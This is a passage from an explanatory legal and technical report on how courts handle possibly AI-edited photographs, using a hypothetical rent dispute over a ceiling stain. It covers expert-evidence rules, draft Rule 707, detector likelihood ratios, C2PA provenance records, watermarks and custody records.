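Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets four conditions for expert testimony. The expert's knowledge must help the factfinder, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. A 2023 amendment added to the rule's text that the proponent must show that each condition is more likely than not met. This was already the law, but Furman explains that many courts had treated the conditions as questions of weight and left jurors to evaluate doubtful methods. According to the note to the amendment, forensic experts should also avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method involves subjective judgement.

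The fourth condition matters a good deal for photographs. An examiner might correctly find that the phone's camera fingerprint is missing from the stain, but then go too far by testifying that the tenant edited the photograph, because the method can't show who held the phone.

Federal courts and most state courts judge reliability by five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), none of which is decisive alone. Some states, including New York, Pennsylvania and Washington, keep the older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires only general acceptance, the last of the five factors. The table applies the factors to the camera fingerprint and to a commercial detector whose maker keeps its workings secret.

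| Daubert factor | Camera fingerprint | Secret commercial detector |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Extensive on older cameras, thinner on recent phones | Outsiders can test it on known pictures, but each new version needs new tests |
| Peer review | About twenty years of published research | Papers can report its accuracy but cannot review its method |
| Error rate | Very low for matching whole pictures from older cameras | Often the company's own figure, for pictures it chose |
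| Standards | General guidance, with no required set of tests | The company sets the threshold and can change it |
| General acceptance | Broad for linking a picture to a camera | Hard to establish while examiners cannot inspect it |

The fingerprint does better on every row, but its lowest error rates are for matching whole pictures to cameras, not for finding a gap in one patch of a dim photograph. A careful judge would ask how often such a gap appears in untouched pictures from the same phone. A court applying *Frye* could admit the finding despite this weakness, because the method became generally accepted through its use on older cameras.

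A detector's secrecy is a limited obstacle because outsiders can still measure its error rates. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran the commercial detector Hive Moderation on 200 images from an OpenAI generator and 200 photographs. The detector caught 84% of the fakes and flagged none of the photographs. With only 200 photographs, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.83%. The photographs were also uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and early 2014, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on pictures from a recent phone.

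The law professors Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney, whose article appears in the agenda of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, would let good independent testing make up for a missing explanation. They borrow a comparison from two AI textbook writers, who ask whether you would rather trust an untried aircraft with a detailed account of why it is safe or an unexplained one that has completed 100 safe flights. Most people would choose the second, provided the earlier flights resembled the one they were about to take.

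When software is secret, nobody can see when the resemblance fails. The same agenda describes an image system that seemed to recognise horses but was responding to a copyright tag found only on the horse pictures. A detector that responds to an AI editor's traces instead of the disputed change has a similar flaw.

Judges have rejected experts who could not explain their software. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a federal court in Delaware excluded a patent expert in *Jackson v. NuVasive* who did not know how one of his tools calculated its scores. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York court distrusted an expert who had checked his damages figures with Microsoft Copilot and could not recall what he had typed. The judge tried Copilot too and got a different value each time. But in *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, the court allowed an engineer to testify after he used ChatGPT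 only to confirm his own finished analysis. An examiner who runs a detector after finding a gap in the fingerprint is much like that engineer, while one who has only the detector's score is closer to the expert in *Weber*.

### Draft Rule 707

Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so it does not clearly apply when a party offers AI output without one. Draft Rule 707 would close this gap. The version in Furman's May 2026 report has five parts:

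- **(a)** If evidence is "a product of artificial intelligence", comes without an expert witness and would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it, the proponent must show that it helps the factfinder, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods and reflects their reliable application.
- **(b)** The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. "In exceptional circumstances" the court may accept other proof on the last three points.
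- **(c)** The proponent must give reasonable notice, so that the other side can respond.
- **(d)** The rule does not cover facts that a court may accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.
- **(e)** Artificial intelligence means a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

Under the accompanying note, a judge should consider, among other things, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it, and whether the opponent has learned enough about how it works. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the output, though validation studies showing a low error rate can justify admitting it.

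An earlier version, published in August 2025, drew 59 written comments. Three supported it as written, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics objected to the phrase "machine-generated evidence", which they thought would cover emails, dashcam videos and fetal heart monitors. The committee replied that the rule covered only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, but the May text no longer includes the phrase or the earlier version's vague exception for "simple scientific instruments".

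Others feared that the rule would make AI evidence easier to admit. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argued that it would let in more unreliable testimony. The law professor Andrea Roth, who first suggested the rule, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth is right that the draft adds a requirement where there are now hardly any. The critics' better point was that the published text let a party meet that requirement without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted to require an expert in every case, because prosecutors often introduce a tool's results through police officers who know how to operate it but not how it works. Part (b) is a compromise with that view.

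The other main complaints were about cost and secrecy. The Department of Justice warned that a party might need two experts, one to vouch for the AI and another to draw a conclusion from its output. A lawyer, Nicolle Snapp-Holloway, objected that nobody may be able to assess a proprietary system's reliability. That is a real problem for a party with no other evidence, but it is a poor reason to let a jury hear the result.

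The committee decided in May not to republish the draft yet and to discuss it with specialists in October. Its members disagreed with some of their guests about how urgent the problem was. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that defenders already face AI analysis offered without an expert, while the Justice Department's representative said the problem had not yet arisen and preferred to have no rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and officials may still shelve the whole AI rules project.

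### A detector score from a lay witness

Suppose the landlord uploads the ceiling photograph to a detection website, gets the answer "87% AI" and offers a printout at trial. Draft Rule 707 would apply because the website makes a prediction about the picture, and a human examiner who gave the same opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702. The draft's note describes almost this situation, in which a technician enters a question and prints the answer without knowing whether it is valid. The landlord would ordinarily need an expert, and a certificate about the website's records would not be enough.

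The answer is less certain under the present rules. Rule 701 stops lay witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge, but the landlord would claim only to be reporting what appeared on a screen. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (his article is summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). A judge could still exclude the landlord's printout as more misleading than useful.

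Bellin would treat such output as hearsay. Witnesses generally cannot repeat what another person told them outside court, and Bellin would extend that ban, with its exceptions, to AI. Furman's report describes the hearsay rule as a poor fit because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker in court, which is impossible with software. The two approaches would probably lead to the same result for the landlord. Rule 707 has the advantage of directing the judge to the detector's error rates, while a hearsay ruling would depend on exceptions written for human speakers.

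Neither approach would keep the score from the judge entirely. The evidence rules, except those on privilege, do not bind judges when they decide whether evidence is admissible. The landlord could therefore give the judge the printout to support a challenge to the photograph, and the judge would have to decide how much weight "87% AI" deserves.

### From a positive result to a probability

The figure on the printout is a score on the company's own scale, and it need not mean that 87% of pictures with that score are fake. What a court needs is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the picture is fake than if it is genuine:

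likelihood ratio = P(finding, if fake) / P(finding, if genuine)

Take a detector that flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine photographs. A flag has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. To get from there to the probability that the ceiling photograph is fake, the court also needs a starting point, because a flag means less when fakes are rare. The calculation is simplest in odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

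If 2% of such pictures are fake, the odds before the test are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 18 gives 18 to 49, a probability of 18/67, or about 27%. If half of such pictures are fake, the odds start at 1 to 1 and end at 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

The same calculation applies to a negative result. The detector passes 10% of fakes and 95% of genuine photographs, so the ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105.

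| Share of such pictures that are fake | Probability of a fake after a flag | Probability of a fake after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 95% | 9.5% |

The landlord's lawyer might correctly tell the jury that the test flags only 5% of genuine photographs, but wrongly conclude that this one has a 95% chance of being fake. If the photograph had a 2% chance of being fake before the test, it is still 73% likely to be genuine after being flagged.

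An expert should therefore report the ratio and leave the starting odds that the photograph was edited to the factfinder, who has heard the other evidence. The landlord's testimony about a hand-sized mark would raise those odds, if believed. They would be greatly lowered by a text message in which the landlord had complained about the size of the stain.

The ratio also depends on which explanations the expert compares. If the tenant admits using an AI editor to straighten the picture, the question is whether the tenant also enlarged the stain. A detector that responds to the editor's traces might flag 90% of pictures whether or not the stain was enlarged. Its ratio would then be 0.90 / 0.90 = 1, and the flag would provide no evidence about the stain, however accurately the detector spots AI.

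Examiners can estimate a ratio for the camera fingerprint too. Suppose the landlord's examiner takes 50 untouched pictures with the tenant's phone in similar light and finds a stain-sized gap in the fingerprint of one. The examiner then edits 50 others with AI and finds such a gap in 40. The ratio is (40/50) / (1/50) = 40. This estimate is rough because one more gap among the untouched pictures would halve it. It is still more informative than an opinion that the gap is "consistent with" editing, which would be true at almost any ratio above zero.

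### Combining two detectors

A landlord with one flag might look for another. If two detectors each have a ratio of 18, multiplying gives 324, which would raise a 2% starting probability to 87%. But multiplying is valid only if, among fakes and among genuine pictures separately, knowing one detector's result doesn't help predict the other's. If the second website runs the same program as the first, it repeats the same mistakes, so the combined ratio is still 18.

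Real pairs of detectors fall somewhere between. Ali tested three open-source detectors on 2,000 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 2,000 photographs. One detector had a ratio of about 5.1 and another about 14.4, which multiply to 73. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have wrongly flagged about 18 of the photographs. The published counts imply that both flagged 32 or 33, and the ratio for a double flag was only about 42. With a 2% starting point, a ratio of 73 would make fakery 60% likely and a ratio of 42 would make it 46% likely, so multiplying the two detectors' ratios would wrongly carry the landlord past "more likely than not".

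Ali's paper, published in July 2026, proposes that forensic examiners should rely on a detector's result only when another detector corroborates it. It cites Scotland, where one witness's testimony alone cannot prove a crucial fact in a criminal case. Ali also ran Hive and OpenAI's check for its own watermark on a subset of 200 fakes and 200 photographs, bringing the total to five methods.

| Rule for calling an image fake | Fakes caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
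|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five flags it | 98% | 28% |
| Any two | 91.5% | 2% |
| Any three | 69% | 0% |

Requiring two detectors to flag a photograph instead of one removes most of the false accusations and misses few additional fakes, which makes it a better rule for a court. The comparison slightly overstates the rule's value, because treating any single flag as proof is a very poor policy. Hive alone caught 168 of the fakes with no false positives, while the two-flag rule caught 183 but wrongly flagged four photographs. Ali acknowledges that making one detector stricter also reduces false positives, and leaves that comparison to later work. All the fakes were wholly generated, so the results can't be applied to a real photograph in which AI has enlarged a stain.

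A corroboration rule also needs the examiner to name the detectors in advance. If a party tried ten detectors with unrelated errors and a 5% false positive rate each, a genuine photograph would get at least two flags about 9% of the time. The party could then show the court those two results without mentioning the other eight. A different kind of evidence, such as a letting agent's inspection photo, is usually better corroboration than a second detector because, although it may also be misleading, it is unlikely to be so for the same reasons as the first detector.

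### Who can get an expert

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier want courts to treat technical screening and expert help as routine once an opponent gives a specific reason to suspect AI, but not to let any single tool decide the matter, according to Legal Theory Blog. This is sound advice on weighing evidence, but it assumes that the parties can find and pay an expert. If an examiner charged $300 an hour, ten hours' work on the tenant's phone would cost $3,000, more than many rent claims are worth. Many trained examiners work in police or government laboratories, which do not generally take private clients.

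That gives prosecutors an advantage over defendants. The US Supreme Court held in *Ake v. Oklahoma* (1985) that a state must give a poor defendant access to a psychiatrist when sanity is a serious issue, and courts have disagreed about how far this extends to other experts. Even where money is available, the defendant's lawyer has to ask for it. In an Alabama murder case, Anthony Ray Hinton's lawyer wrongly believed that the state would pay no more than $1,000 for a firearms expert and called one he knew to be inadequate. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that this was deficient representation. Hinton left prison the next year, after nearly three decades on death row.

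Criminal defendants have one protection that civil parties lack. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a prosecution expert may not support an opinion by relaying findings that an absent analyst made for use in the prosecution. The examiner who tested the photograph therefore normally has to testify and answer questions about the work. The defence cannot question a detector, and could test it on other pictures only if the company sells access and its licence allows the tests, which is why Roth wanted judges to ask about research licences.

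Rule 706 partly addresses this problem by letting a federal judge appoint an expert, at a party's request or on the judge's own initiative. Many states have a similar rule. The expert must report any findings to both sides, and either side can call and cross-examine the expert or bring its own. Public funds cover the fee in criminal cases. In most civil cases the parties pay in whatever shares the judge sets, so a judge could order the landlord to advance the whole fee, then reallocate it after the verdict.

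Judges have seldom used their power to appoint a neutral expert, partly because American courts expect the parties to produce the evidence. A neutral expert also has great influence, particularly if jurors are told that the judge appointed the expert, and an error by that expert may go unchallenged. The risk is worth taking when the alternative is one expert hired by the richer party. The risk is smaller if the judge asks a narrow question, such as whether the file on a tenant's phone came straight from the camera app, which an examiner might answer in a few hours. If the answer was no, a tenant without a lawyer would still have to cross-examine the expert alone.

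## Signed provenance records, watermarks and custody records

A provenance record is a signed account, attached to a photograph's file, of how the picture came about and what software later changed. A phone or camera can record this history as it happens. Without such a record, an expert who examines the photograph months later has to infer its history from traces in the file. Most provenance records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with more than 300 members, including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The records are known publicly as Content Credentials.

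### How a camera signs a photograph

The technical standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes what happens when a suitable phone takes a picture:

1. The camera app lists facts about the picture, such as which device made it, and can add a thumbnail.
2. It calculates a hash value of the picture and adds it to the list, which ties the record to that picture.
3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that the phone's owner is not supposed to be able to read.
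4. It stores the record in the image file with a certificate, in which an outside authority confirms whose key it is.

If someone later edits the picture with software that supports the standard, the software adds a new signed entry and keeps the old one. C2PA recommends adding an entry at significant events, such as exporting the finished picture, rather than after every small change.

Without the signature, a forger could edit the picture and write its new hash into the record. RSA is one kind of signature, and a toy version shows how it works. Suppose the phone reduces the whole record to the number 4. Its private key is 7, and its public key, which anyone may know, is the pair 3 and 33. The phone raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, a verifier raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches.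 If a forger changes the record so that it reduces to 5, the signature still gives 4 and the check fails. Calculating a signature that gives 5 requires the private key. Anyone could guess a key as small as 7, but real RSA keys have hundreds of digits. Many cameras use a different formula for the same purpose.

A verifier, which can be a free website, recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the record, tests the signature with the public key, and checks whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. In C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), "valid" means that nobody has altered the record or the picture since signing, though the signer may be unknown to C2PA. "Trusted" means that the signer's certificate also comes from an authority on the list. If the verifier finds no record, either nobody made one or it has been lost.

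### A record for the ceiling photograph

Suppose the real stain was the size of a hand and the flatmate used an AI editor to enlarge it in the photo. If the tenant's phone and the editor both support the standard, a simplified version of the record would have two entries.

| Item | Entry from the phone | Entry from the AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Created with a camera | Edited with generative AI |
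| Source | None | The phone's picture, with its entry |
| Time | 3 March, 19:42 | 3 March, 20:15 |
| Hash value of the picture | 7c1e…a94b | d402…5f18 |
| Thumbnail | Ceiling with a hand-sized stain | Ceiling with a metre-wide stain |
| Signing key certified for | Phone manufacturer | Software company |

This record would settle the case, because the second entry shows the AI edit and the thumbnail in the first shows how large the stain was before the edit. The honest tenant would learn of the flatmate's edit by uploading the file to a verifier.

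Few forgers would help an examiner in this way. If the flatmate used an editor that changed the pixels but left the phone's record in place, the hashes would no longer match and the verifier would report a problem. If the editor deleted the record, the verifier would find nothing, and the tenant's file would look like the great majority of photographs, which never had a record.

### What a valid record proves

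If the tenant's file had a valid, trusted provenance record containing only the phone's entry, the landlord could hardly claim that someone had edited the photo afterwards. Such a record is better evidence than most forensic tests can provide, and it takes seconds to check. It also doesn't depend on the tenant's memory, which can be wrong even when the tenant is honest.

However, the record doesn't identify the tenant. The signature comes from the company whose hardware or software made the record, as Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains. A separate, optional statement can name the photographer, but without it the tenant would still have to testify to taking the picture.

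A valid record also does not prove that the scene was real. If the tenant had enlarged a stain with cold tea before photographing it, the photograph would still get a valid record. C2PA (2025) stresses that its records do not indicate whether the information in them is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) likewise explains that a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the information since a particular key signed it, but the signer could have included a false statement.

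The tenant could also enlarge the stain with AI, display the result on a good screen and photograph the screen. The phone would correctly record that its camera took the picture. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* guards against this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional and not an image on a screen. But a close-up of a stained ceiling is nearly flat too, so the check would probably help only if the picture included something that stands out from it, like the light fitting or the curtain rail.

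### The Nikon certificates

A signature is reliable only while nobody else can use the key or trick the camera into misusing it. The best-documented failure involved Nikon's Z6III camera. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let the camera sign photographs once its owner had loaded a certificate from Nikon's cloud service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture from a camera without a certificate. He later got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane.

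The camera had signed an image it should have rejected, though nobody had stolen a key. Nikon suspended the service and told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued, so their pictures' credentials could no longer serve as proof of provenance. This was the right response, but honest photographers also lost their proof. If the tenant had photographed the ceiling with a Z6III that week, the landlord could have cited Nikon's email to challenge the photograph's credentials.

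Revoking a certificate, which makes it invalid, works only if verifiers check for the revocation. PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not check by default. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested Horshack's image more than six months after Nikon revoked the certificate. Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and another tool reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

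Other devices have had problems too. In August 2026, Buchanan published an AI-generated image that a verifier accepted as an unedited photograph from a Google Pixel phone (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). Cameras and phones are hard to secure because each one carries its own private key, and the owner, who may be the forger, has unlimited time to attack the device. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) conclude that a record added by a conventional offline camera cannot give high confidence. They recommend keeping the key in a secure enclave, a protected part of the device's chip.

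### Dates, places and expired certificates

Golaszewski and colleagues, including a researcher from the US National Security Agency, also examined the standard itself. Three of their findings would matter in the ceiling case.

An outside service can add a signed timestamp to a provenance record, but nothing else in the signed data refers to that timestamp, so anyone can replace it with one that has a different date. Verifiers displayed the altered date without a warning. If the tenant and landlord disagreed about whether the picture was taken before or after the repainting, the message in which the tenant sent it would be safer evidence than the timestamp.

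Anyone can also change the recorded location in photographs from some phones. The record is stored in the image file, so the hash has to skip the part that contains it. The standard lets manufacturers exclude other parts as well, partly so that people can remove their location for privacy. The researchers changed the GPS position in a Pixel 10 Pro photograph, and a verifier displayed the false position without detecting the change. They note that the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard, from January 2026, adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

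A signed record can also fail verification once its certificate expires. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA's remedy is to add a timestamp before the certificate expires, which proves that the signature already existed. Lawsuits often take longer than a year, so the tenant's lawyer should run the file through a verifier at the first meeting and save the result.

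Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence. This is sound advice for anyone who would accept a tick on a website as proof, but it is too strict for a court with an expert, who can look up revoked certificates, compare several verifiers and ignore the recorded date and location. The difficulty is paying for the expert, as it is with other expert evidence.

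### Why a missing record proves little

Support for signed records has grown quickly, mostly on expensive devices. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera with the feature was Leica's M11-P, in October 2023. Canon, Google, Nikon and Sony have since added it to some models. Individual photographers can now buy a licence to use Sony's checking service, Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's own testing programme.

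Apple joined in September with a different design. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro camera mode that signs the data as it leaves the sensor. Apple's servers then turn the data into a finished picture and sign that too. This leaves less opportunity to alter the picture inside the phone before it is signed, but developers who discussed the design pointed out that the camera would still sign a photograph of a screen.

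Very few pictures in circulation carry a signed provenance record. The press standards body IPTC samples images from news sites around the world, and in July 2026 its *C2PA content credentials* reported records on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%. OpenAI had signed six of the fifteen and no camera manufacturer had signed any, so among these few records, a record was more likely to indicate an AI tool than a camera. One no longer matched its image, probably because the site had compressed the picture after it was signed.

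Screenshots and most uploads remove a photograph's signed provenance record. Goedecke gives the example of a signed image that loses its record when someone sends it in a Facebook message. LinkedIn and YouTube display these records, but messaging apps matter more in a rent dispute. The landlord's copy of the ceiling photograph would probably have no record even if the tenant's phone had made one.

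Suppose 0.22% of genuine photographs have a record and no fakes do. All fakes and 99.78% of genuine photographs then lack a record. The likelihood ratio for a missing record is 1 / 0.9978, or about 1.002, so its absence is practically no evidence that a photograph is fake.

A missing record is stronger evidence of editing when the file is the native one from a phone that signs every picture. If 99% of untouched files on such phones have a record, and half of edited ones have lost it, a missing record is 50 times as likely in an edited file as in an untouched one (0.50 / 0.01). The landlord's lawyer should therefore ask whether the other pictures from that evening have records. If they all do, the tenant needs to explain why this one doesn't.

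### Invisible watermarks

Signed records are easy to lose because they are stored alongside the image data. An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot. AI companies use watermarks to identify their tools' output. A watermark can also carry a reference number for finding a stored copy of a lost record.

A simple watermark might raise or lower the brightness of 10,000 pixels by one level out of 256, a change too small to see, following a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. To find the mark, a decoder multiplies each pixel's deviation from its surroundings by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and adds up the results. The total is about 10,000 in a marked picture, because each pixel contributes 1 on average, and about 0 in an unmarked one, because the deviations cancel out. If ordinary deviations are around 10 levels, chance typically moves the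 total by 10 × √10,000 = 1,000, so a total of 10,000 is unmistakable. If someone crops away three quarters of the picture, the expected total falls to 2,500 and the typical chance variation to 500, so the mark is still clear if the decoder can line up the pattern. If an AI model redraws the picture and keeps only what is visible, the pattern may disappear.

Modern watermarking systems train neural networks to choose patterns that are harder to destroy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, collects results for watermarks that software adds to finished pictures. The table shows how often decoders detected each of four such watermarks when set to wrongly detect a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures.

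| Watermark | After AI redrew the picture | After an edit to the whole picture | After an edit to part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN (2019) | 11.3% | 14.8% | 45.6% |
| StegaStamp (2020) | 91.6% | 78.7% | 99.0% |
| TrustMark (2023) | 21.7% | 69.0% | 68.2% |
| VINE-R (2025) | 99.8% | 93.0% | 96.5% |

StegaStamp survived well partly because it changes the picture most. VINE-R is less visible and survived even better, but its detection rate fell to 36.3% when AI turned the marked picture into a video. Deliberate attacks are a bigger problem than editing. Young and colleagues cite research that removed watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Jia and colleagues describe an audit of marks used by one family of image generators, in which a single marked picture could be enough to remove the mark or imitate it on another picture. A dishonest landlord might then add an AI company's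 mark to a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated.

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence for an AI edit than finding none is against one. Suppose half of all AI edits come from tools that add a mark, 80% of the marks survive a messaging app, and a decoder wrongly finds a mark in 0.1% of unedited pictures. The decoder would then find a mark in 40% of AI-edited pictures. Finding one would multiply the odds of an AI edit by a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.001 = 400, while finding none would multiply them by 0.60 / 0.999, or about 0.6. Even a genuine mark shows only that the tool processed the picture, not that it changed the disputed detail, such as a stain.

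### Combining records and watermarks

C2PA recommends combining signed records with watermarks and fingerprints. A fingerprint here is a short code that software calculates from a picture's general appearance, so slightly altered copies give the same or a similar code. A company can store the code with the record and use it to look for a match when a picture has lost both its record and its watermark. Near matches can be wrong, so a person has to compare the pictures.

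Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from the three methods. Only 20 gave high confidence, and in all of them the file either still had a valid record or had a watermark leading to a stored record whose hash matched the file exactly. Both require an unchanged file, so the landlord's compressed copy could not qualify. Its watermark might still lead to the original record, and if that record included a thumbnail, a judge could compare the stain in the thumbnail with the stain in the copy by eye.

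The same report warns of reversal attacks, in which someone uses accurate technology to make a real picture look false. The landlord could use an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from the wall in the tenant's genuine photograph, then offer the court the edited file, whose record would truthfully list an AI edit. The court might wrongly conclude that the picture was false, the kind of mistake users made about Khanna's football picture. The report recommends that verifiers show where the edit occurred and, if possible, what the picture looked like before it. The tenant could also expose the trick by producing the native file.

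### A numerical test for courts

*Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) proposes a "proof object" that combines an item's signed provenance record, a watermark score, a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model made the item, and a description of how people have processed it since. Under this proposal, a court would admit the item if the combined result gave a likelihood ratio of at least 10 in favour of its claimed origin.

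They tested their method on AI-generated images, audio and video, and set it so that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked media. The table gives the share of items whose marks or records they could still verify.

| What happened to the item | Signed record | Best single watermark | All methods combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Compression, cropping or platform processing | 0% | 86.2% | 92.1% |
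| Another AI model redrew it | 0% | 67.1% | 78.4% |
| Someone tried to remove the watermark | 0% | 24.3% | 41.3% |

These figures are good support for using several methods together. The threshold for admission is much less convincing, because the published formula cannot reach it. Each of the three technical checks gets a score s between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and the formula combines them as follows:

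L = 1 − (1 − w₁s₁)(1 − w₂s₂)(1 − w₃s₃)

The method then treats L / (1 − L) as the likelihood ratio. The weights for court use are 0.60 for the record, 0.30 for the watermark and 0.10 for the proof about the model. An item with a perfect score on all three has an L of 1 − (0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.748 and a ratio of 0.748 / 0.252, or about 3, so it would fail the test for admission.

Even with corrected weights, requiring a ratio of 10 would be stricter than US law. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 10 gives a probability of 91%, while the preponderance standard requires only more than 50% and the sufficiency standard requires less than that. The proposal also works better for AI output than for the tenant's ceiling photograph. An old phone adds no record, watermark or proof about a model, so the genuine picture would score zero on every check.

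### What EU and California law require

Lawmakers have started to require marks on AI output. California will also require new cameras to offer signed records or something similar.

| From | Law | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | AI companies must mark generated or manipulated images in a form that software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes must label them |
| August 2026 | California AI Transparency Act | AI companies must put a hidden disclosure in images their systems create or alter, and offer the public a tool to check for it |
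| January 2027 | California | Large online platforms must look for standard provenance data, keep it where technically feasible and show it to users |
| 1 January 2028 | California | Makers of new phones, cameras and recorders for sale in the state must give users the option of adding provenance data |

The AI Omnibus, an EU regulation that amended the AI Act in July, gave AI systems on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to start marking images, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). It also postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, but the transparency duties still apply from 2 August apart from that grace period, as the law firm COBALT notes. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated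 content* describes as practical steps towards compliance. The marking duty doesn't cover AI that only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the picture. Straightening the ceiling photograph would probably be exempt, but enlarging the stain should not be.

These laws should make marks on AI-edited photographs more common, but they will do little about people who remove marks or run freely available models on their own computers. California's law calls for disclosures that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where feasible, but Young and colleagues consider this level of durability beyond current technology. They also fear that platforms will display ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit, as if it were as secure as a signed record.

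### Custody records

Most photographs that reach court in the next few years will have no signature from the camera. The next best protection is to preserve the file's contents as early as possible and record who handles it from then on.

When police examiners seize a phone, they copy its contents with equipment that prevents changes, calculate hash values and write them in a log. A technician can later use the values to certify the copy under Rule 902(14). The tenant could get much of the benefit by having a lawyer or technician copy and hash the picture. An online timestamp service can also sign the hash and the date without receiving the picture. The tenant should have the picture hashed as early as possible, because a hash calculated on the evening of the photograph would expose an edit that the flatmate made the next day.

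Custody records for police body camera footage are more automated. At the end of a shift, the officer puts the camera in a dock, which uploads the recordings to a central store. In a typical system, the store calculates a hash for each recording, logs everyone who views or copies it, and saves any edit, such as a blurred face, as a new file. It also keeps the original to compare with altered copies, such as the one alleged in the Jaxen Cole case.

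The store can't protect a recording before it arrives. In 2018 the security researcher Josh Mitchell examined body cameras from five manufacturers and found that an attacker could download footage from four of them, change it and put it back without leaving a trace. Officers can also fail to switch the camera on, and no log will show what it would have recorded. Defence lawyers should therefore ask for the camera's own records as well as the store's log.

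Controlled-capture apps are designed to secure a picture from the moment it is taken until it is stored. The International Bar Association launched one of the best known, eyeWitness to Atrocities, in 2015 for people documenting war crimes and other abuses. Users have to take pictures inside the app and cannot import them. The app records the time, the phone's location, and nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi networks that can confirm the location. It also calculates a hash and keeps the picture in encrypted storage until the user sends it to a secure server, where the organisation logs everyone who has access. The photographer doesn't have to be available to testify, which matters when testifying would be dangerous. Investigators still rely heavily on footage without such protection, including for cases at the International Criminal Court.

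ProofMode, another such app, leaves control with the user, who can keep its signed file of hashes and sensor readings with the picture or share it. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and its partners began this work about fifteen years ago because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. The eyeWitness approach gives stronger evidence of custody because the photographer never holds the only copy, but it requires users to trust an organisation with material that could endanger them.

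None of these apps can stop a user from photographing a screen or a staged scene, but they make it harder to do so unnoticed, because the location and time also have to fit. They suit planned photographs best. A letting agent could use one to photograph every ceiling at the start and end of a tenancy, but a tenant who notices a stain will probably use the phone's ordinary camera.

### Privacy, older phones and dependence on companies

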